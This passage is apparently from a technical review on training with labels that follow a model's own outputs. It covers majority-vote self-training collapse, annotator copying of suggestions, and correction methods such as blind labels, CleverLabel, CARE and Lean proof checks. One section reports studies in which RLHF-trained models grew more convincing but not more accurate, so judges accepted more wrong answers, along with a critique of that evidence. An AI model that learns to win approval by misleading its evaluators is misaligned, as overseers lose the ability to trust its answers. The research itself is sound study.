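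He and colleagues found that the gains did not last in longer runs on larger datasets. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 maths problems, majority-vote training at first matched or exceeded training on correct answers. Then reward accuracy and test accuracy fell while the training reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi reported that reward accuracy in one such run fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps. Changing the sampling temperature, batch size, penalty or number of attempts mostly affected when training deteriorated. Even with the most stable combination of settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

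He and colleagues ran 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Runs with up to 128 problems remained stable, while those with 512 or more deteriorated. He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally, and the 32-problem run did move about half as far from the starting model as the 512-problem run. Small sets may also be stable because the updates stop. The model sees each problem more often, so its votes soon become unanimous and the advantages fall to zero, while a larger set keeps supplying problems on which its answers still differ.

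Training on a small set of problems could improve accuracy even when nearly all the majority answers were wrong. He et al. selected 32 problems on which the model favoured a wrong answer. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers were right, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved. In another experiment, they rewarded confidence instead of agreement and trained on one problem at a time. Training separately on six problems where the most rewarded answer was mostly wrong led the model to answer two other problems correctly. Greater consistency can thus help on problems where the model already favours the right answer, even if it strengthens mistakes on the training problems.

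*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) argues that collapse can also occur when updates on different problems push the model in a shared direction, and that it begins sharply above a critical number of problems. This number is roughly proportional to 1/λ², where λ measures how strongly the problems affect one another, so halving λ allows about four times as many problems. In the paper's experiments, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. Models that began with confident answers never collapsed. The theory could rank runs by risk, but its predictions of which runs would collapse were no more accurate than predicting collapse every time.

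Recovering from collapse can be harder than preventing it. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) gradually changed how strongly training encouraged varied answers on 64 multiple-choice questions. In three of four comparisons, restoring a collapsed model took stronger encouragement than keeping a healthy model from collapsing. In one collapsed state, the model favoured the same letter for every question and its accuracy was 12%.

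Average accuracy can rise even as the model gets worse on many problems. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 60% on half the problems and 30% on the other half, where a wrong answer is the most likely one. If training raises the probability of the most likely answer to 100% on every problem, average accuracy rises from 45% to 50%, but accuracy on the second half falls from 30% to zero.

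In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern by tracking individual problems. Across two benchmarks, the three models they tested got worse on 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%. The losses were largest in the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B. On MATH-500, it got worse on 53.8% of the problems and learned to solve 0.2%, even though its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Qwen3-4B, which already answered most of the problems reliably, got worse on only 0.8%.

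Lin and colleagues found that wrong majorities rarely reversed once established. For Llama on MATH-500, the right answer appeared in 41.1% of attempts while the vote winners were still changing, but in only 3.3% after they had settled. When winners start changing less often, a developer can therefore infer that answers are becoming fixed, but not whether they are right, because votes also settle when the model is learning correctly.

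*RESTRAIN* (2025) found that the chance of a majority answer being right fell almost linearly as its share of the vote fell. But majority-vote training increases the majority answer's share, including on problems where that answer is wrong, so a large majority late in training may reflect the training more than the quality of the answer.

### Raters and judges who accept more mistakes

Training can also raise a human or model judge's false positive rate, because the remaining mistakes become more convincing. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a weak language model judged medical answers against set criteria. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend. In another experiment, a verifier without a reference answer rejected 68% of wrong solutions from a weak model but only 17% of those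 from a stronger one. That experiment compared different models without reinforcement learning, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study of this effect in people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a reward model to predict human preferences, then uses that model's scores to train the language model. In the study, language models answered questions about long stories and wrote programs, and people had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was right. After training, the models were more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs.

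The cause is less certain than it appears from these figures. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training process had cut the stories short. In 86% to 88% of examples, the model didn't have enough text to determine the right answer. The reward model saw the question, the possible answers and the model's argument, but none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the text.

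Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the story questions, using a general reward model, but with full stories instead of shortened ones. Among other changes, they also switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the training reward rose, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50% or fallen slightly even though the reward rose. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in learning, but it can't by itself explain why accuracy fell in the original experiment.

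According to Chandna and colleagues, the original paper's lead author defended the reward model's limited information as a feature of the design, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. Real raters sometimes lack the time or information to check an answer. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers, but doubt that this experiment shows how often it happens in ordinary RLHF. They also found shortened prompts in the programming task but didn't retrain those models. They didn't repeat the human study either, so nobody has tested whether people would accept fewer wrong answers from the corrected model.

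## Breaking the link between labels and model outputs

If majority votes, robust losses and noise correction fail because label errors follow the model's output, they should work again once the labels no longer depend on that output. Researchers have tried hiding the model's suggestions, estimating and subtracting their influence, and paying for outside checks. The results mostly support this explanation, but several experiments replaced or removed wrong labels, which would help even if the errors were random.

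### Withholding suggestions at random

A labeller who never sees the model's answer can't copy it, so a = 0 and P(ỹ | x, y, f(x)) reduces to P(ỹ | x, y).

A project can measure copying without hiding every suggestion. It hides the suggestion on a random share of items and compares how often labellers disagree with the model in the two groups. Let d₀ be the disagreement rate when the suggestion is hidden and d₁ the rate when it is visible. As with the students who corrected the taggers' output, the relative drop in disagreement gives the adoption probability:

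a = 1 − d₁/d₀

In the running example, a blind labeller disagrees with the model on 18% of inputs. Half of these are slips where the model is right, and half are correct labels where it is wrong. Suppose a project labels 10,000 inputs and hides the suggestion on 1,000 of them. If a = 0.5, it should find about 180 disagreements among the 1,000 blind labels and 810 among the 9,000 assisted ones, and 1 − 0.09/0.18 gives 0.5. With n₀ blind and n₁ assisted labels, the standard error is approximately

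(d₁/d₀) √[(1 − d₀)/(n₀d₀) + (1 − d₁)/(n₁d₁)]

which is 0.038 here, for a 95% margin of error of 0.07. The interval runs from 0.43 to 0.57, so it just includes the threshold of 0.44. A margin of 0.05 takes about 22,000 inputs with 2,200 of them blind, or about 10,000 inputs with 4,000 blind.

Random assignment makes the two groups of inputs equally hard on average, so this comparison can separate errors caused by copying the model from errors on inputs that are hard for everyone, which an audit of assisted labels can't do.

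The estimate is still an average. If labellers copy 80% of the model's mistakes but only 20% of its correct answers, d₁ and the estimate are again 9% and 0.5, yet 82% of the labels on the model's mistakes are wrong. Detecting this requires experts to relabel a sample from each group. With 1,000 inputs per group, each sample contains about 100 model errors, enough to estimate a on those errors to within about 0.11.

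The blind labels are also useful for training, but at 10% of all labels, they are slightly too few to make most labels correct on the model's mistakes. There, the combined labels would be 0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 10% = 50.5% wrong. Giving each blind label five times the weight of an assisted one lowers this to 39%.

Labellers who see the model's suggestions on most items may learn its habits and apply them to the rest. Schroeder and colleagues avoided this by assigning each crowdworker to a single condition and using the same 200 excerpts in every condition. However, differences between the groups of crowdworkers add to the uncertainty.

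### Correcting for acceptance bias

CleverLabel keeps the suggestions and tries to remove their influence afterwards. Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Label Smarter, Not Harder*, designed it for ambiguous images, where several people label each image and their vote shares become its label. They compared votes made with and without a proposed class, and found that the probability A of accepting a proposal rises almost linearly with P, the share of people who would choose that class unprompted:

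A = δ + (1* − δ)P

Here 1* is an upper limit close to 1. If it equals 1, this is the copying model, with δ as the adoption probability. Solving for P gives the correction:

P = (A − δ)/(1* − δ)

CleverLabel limits the result to between 0 and 1 and divides the remaining probability among the other classes according to the votes of people who rejected the proposal. It also blends in the typical confusions for each class.

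On the inputs the model gets wrong in the running example, 55% of labels repeat its answer. With δ = 0.5, the formula corrects this to 10%, the error rate of a labeller working alone. But the assisted votes alone don't determine δ. If 82% of people accept a proposal, δ could be 0.1 and P 0.8, or δ could be 0.64 and P 0.5. Only labels from people who didn't see the suggestion can show how much of the agreement is due to the suggestion and how much to the class being a popular choice anyway.

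A rough estimate of δ is often enough to find the right class. In the running example, any estimate between 0.1 and 0.9 puts the right answer ahead on every input, given enough votes. But the correction needs many more votes. On inputs the model gets wrong, estimating P to the same precision takes about eleven times as many assisted votes as blind votes.

Schmarje and colleagues estimated offsets from 10% for CIFAR-10 photographs to 58% for plankton images. They still set δ to 0.1 in most experiments because they expected that real projects couldn't estimate it precisely. This low value may explain why much of the bias remained. On a set of mouse-bone images, showing the proposed class raised its average share of the votes from 73.2% to 85.0%, and CleverLabel lowered it only to 82.3%. The user study's estimate of δ for these images was 0.36, and the rise in vote share implies about 0.44.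 Across four datasets, the correction removed between 20% and 65% of the bias.

*Annotating Ambiguous Images* (2023) recommends CleverLabel for projects that show proposals, and Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, used its correction on a much larger scale. They relabelled objects in four widely used image collections, with at least 11 votes per object. Each voter saw a proposed class, which came from an earlier annotator and not from a model. For a small set of objects, they also collected votes without a proposal:

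| Objects | Extra vote share for the proposed class, before correction | After correction | Fall in distance from the unprompted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, kitchen items | 16.8 points | 7.2 points | 9.2% |
| Pascal VOC | 7.0 | 3.2 | 7.2% |
| Cityscapes | 6.1 | 5.5 | 0.1% |
| COCO, animals | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.0% |
| KITTI | −1.8 | −1.5 | 1.4% |

The correction more than halved the average bias in two cases, but it moved the labels of individual objects only slightly closer to the unprompted ones. Part of the remaining difference is probably sampling noise, since each label is based on a limited number of votes. A single offset also can't fit both the objects that people recognise immediately and those for which they rely on the proposal. Penquitt and colleagues found that the bias varied by dataset and class, with little or none in KITTI, a set of street scenes.

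### True labels for a fifth of the problems

When a language model trains on its own majority votes, every label comes from the model. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong vote. The vote may, by chance, differ from the answer the model gives most often, or that answer may be wrong. Sampling more attempts reduces the first error, but only outside information can correct the second.

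*When Self-Belief Misleads* tested how much outside information a model needs. Majority-vote training on 17,398 maths problems led to the usual collapse, but performance stayed stable when every wrong majority answer was given a weight of zero. This is good evidence that the wrong labels caused the collapse, but it doesn't show that the cause was their dependence on the model. Testing that would require a comparison with the same number of random errors.

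The researchers then supplied true answers for 20% of the problems. To choose them, they compared the GRPO scores that the attempts would get under the true answer, A, with those under the majority answer, Ã, and measured the distance ‖A − Ã‖. Suppose five of eight attempts give the same wrong answer:

- If the other three are right, the two sets of scores are exact opposites and the distance is 5.7, the maximum.
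- If only one is right, it is 4.9.
- If none is right, it is 2.8, because the true answer rewards nobody and produces no update.

The distance between the updates from the majority label and the true label is zero when the majority is right. It is also zero when all eight attempts agree on a wrong answer, because neither label produces an update. A true label is therefore most useful while the model still sometimes gives the right answer, and is too late to help once the model has stopped giving it.

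Calculating this distance requires the true answer, so a developer can't use it to decide which answers to buy. The paper's practical method, CARE, trains small classifiers on the labels bought so far. They predict the distance from the spread of the votes, the length of the attempts and the model's internal activations. CARE buys answers for 20% of the problems, keeps the 10% to 25% of majority answers that look most reliable, and discards the rest. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was:

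| Labels used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True answers for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| True answers for the 20% with the largest distance, votes for the rest | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True answers for all | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Random selection barely helped. This fits the region model, in which a randomly selected fifth is too few to outweigh the pseudo-labels. Selecting by distance helped the two larger models but not the smallest. CARE closed 55% to 88% of the gap to full supervision.

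Discarding majority votes may account for much of CARE's advantage. Training on the true answers alone worked better than also training on all the remaining majority votes, even when the problems given true answers were chosen at random. On a set of logic puzzles, CARE used no majority votes for the 1.7B model. The model reached 21.0% with true answers for a fifth of the puzzles, compared with 20.9% with true answers for all of them and 3.6% with majority votes only. On the maths problems, though, removing the reliable majority answers from CARE lowered accuracy for all three models.

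The purchase was simulated, with error-free answers taken from an existing dataset. Choosing which answers to buy added about 8% to the training time.

### Proof checks on majority answers

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a proof checker instead of purchased answers. The method still picks the most common answer among the model's attempts, but rewards it only if a separate system can prove it in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. A wrong answer therefore earns no reward just for being common. Because the method checks only the most common answer, it needs one verification per problem.

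If no proof succeeds, a fallback rule penalises the winning answer and favours the others, especially those that several attempts share. Suppose five of eight attempts give the winning answer, two give a second answer and one gives a third. With a penalty strength of 1, the rewards per attempt are −0.23, +0.49 and +0.18 respectively, which add up to zero over the eight attempts. Training can therefore continue without rewarding an unproved majority. However, a proof can also fail because the system mistranslated the problem into Lean or ran out of search time, and the fallback then penalises a right answer.

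Chen and colleagues tested three models with up to 7 billion parameters. They report that accuracy on a single attempt was comparable to that of models trained on true answers, and that accuracy over several attempts was higher. For one of these models, Gupta and Joshi report an average over nine benchmarks of 35.40 with the proof check and 35.56 with true answers.

The proof check is not perfect either. Gupta and Joshi put the pipeline's precision at 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepts are wrong. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may mistranslate the original problem. The result was still close to that with true answers, perhaps because translation errors have little to do with which wrong answer the model tends to give.

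Even a poor check can help if it adds information that the vote lacks. Liao and colleagues checked the model's attempts by running code and gave those that passed more weight in the vote. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 25% to 39% of the attempts that passed were correct, yet training on the weighted vote beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the attempts that failed the same check made the results worse.

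### Rechecking reference answers

Sometimes the answer key already contains wrong labels. Gupta and Joshi conclude that rechecking the key is the only remedy that has worked, based on Zhu and Kang's experiments, in which five modified algorithms failed. In a corrected key, ỹ = y whatever the model outputs, so correcting it removes all label errors, including those that follow the model.

Correcting the labels can take considerable work. According to Gupta and Joshi, errors affect 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of judgments on steps in maths solutions. In reinforcement learning, a developer with little time could begin with the answer keys that some of the model's attempts match, since keys that no attempt matches produce no update.

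A common alternative is to recheck only the labels that conflict with a model's predictions, although this misses errors that match those predictions. Penquitt and colleagues tested several such methods on the real errors they found in the four image collections. The best one ranked the detector's unmatched predictions by confidence. It found 44% to 62% of the errors, and 28% to 57% of the cases it flagged were real errors.

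### Where independent labels are hard to get

A second language model is cheaper than a person, but its mistakes may be the same. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, carried about as much information as two independent votes. If every pair of judges has a correlation of ρ, the usual formula for the effective number of votes is

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which gives 2 for nine judges when ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3 votes. Methods for combining the judges more cleverly closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

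Where the model's decisions affect the outcomes, withholding its output means overriding it for some cases. A lender could offer ordinary terms to a random tenth of the borrowers its model rates as risky. In the earlier example, where the model wrongly rated 100 sound borrowers as risky, all ten borrowers offered these terms would repay, which is strong evidence against the ratings. But a hospital that withholds warnings for a random tenth of its patients may harm people the warnings would have saved. Where withholding is unacceptable, hospitals have to use other remedies, such as dropping the suspect records, which worked fairly well in the clinical simulations.

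### When suggestions are worth keeping

People who label without seeing the model's suggestions also make errors, sometimes more than the model does. In the German tweet experiment, students who saw suggestions labelled the control tweets more accurately than students who didn't. Schmarje and colleagues cite a study of 54 people in which suggestions made labelling both faster and more accurate.

The copying model shows when this happens. An assisted labeller is wrong with probability a(1 − q) + (1 − a)e, where q is the model's accuracy, so suggestions reduce errors whenever the model is more accurate than the labeller. With a = 0.5 and e = 0.1, the share of wrong labels over all inputs is:

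| Model accuracy | One blind label | One assisted label | Majority of five blind labels | Majority of five assisted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 15% | 0.9% | 12% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 0.9% | 6.0% |
| 97% | 10% | 6.5% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 5.5% | 0.9% | 0.7% |

With one label per input, model suggestions help once the model is more than 90% accurate. With five, the model has to be almost 99% accurate, because voting removes labellers' own slips but not the errors they copy from the model. Suggestions therefore make most sense for projects that can afford only one label per input and whose model is more accurate than their labellers.

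Showing annotators the model's outputs makes less sense if the labels will train the next model. At a = 0.5, 55% of the labels on the model's mistakes are wrong, however rare those mistakes are. If the current model is 99% accurate, the next one would therefore, with enough data, learn to repeat the 1% of errors. Blind labels would remove those errors, despite containing almost twice as many errors overall. The total number of errors matters more if people will use the labels directly, for instance to sort documents.

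It is also uncertain whether model suggestions save time. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, crowdworkers took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4. The assisted groups had to answer an extra question about the suggestions, which may explain the difference, but the experiment provides no evidence that the suggestions saved time. The assisted workers did report more confidence in their answers.

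A project can show labellers the model's suggestions where the model is probably right and hide them elsewhere. If the project uses the model's own confidence to decide which to show, labellers will see all of the model's confident mistakes. Hiding a random share of the confident suggestions as well would let labellers judge for themselves some of the inputs the model confidently got wrong.
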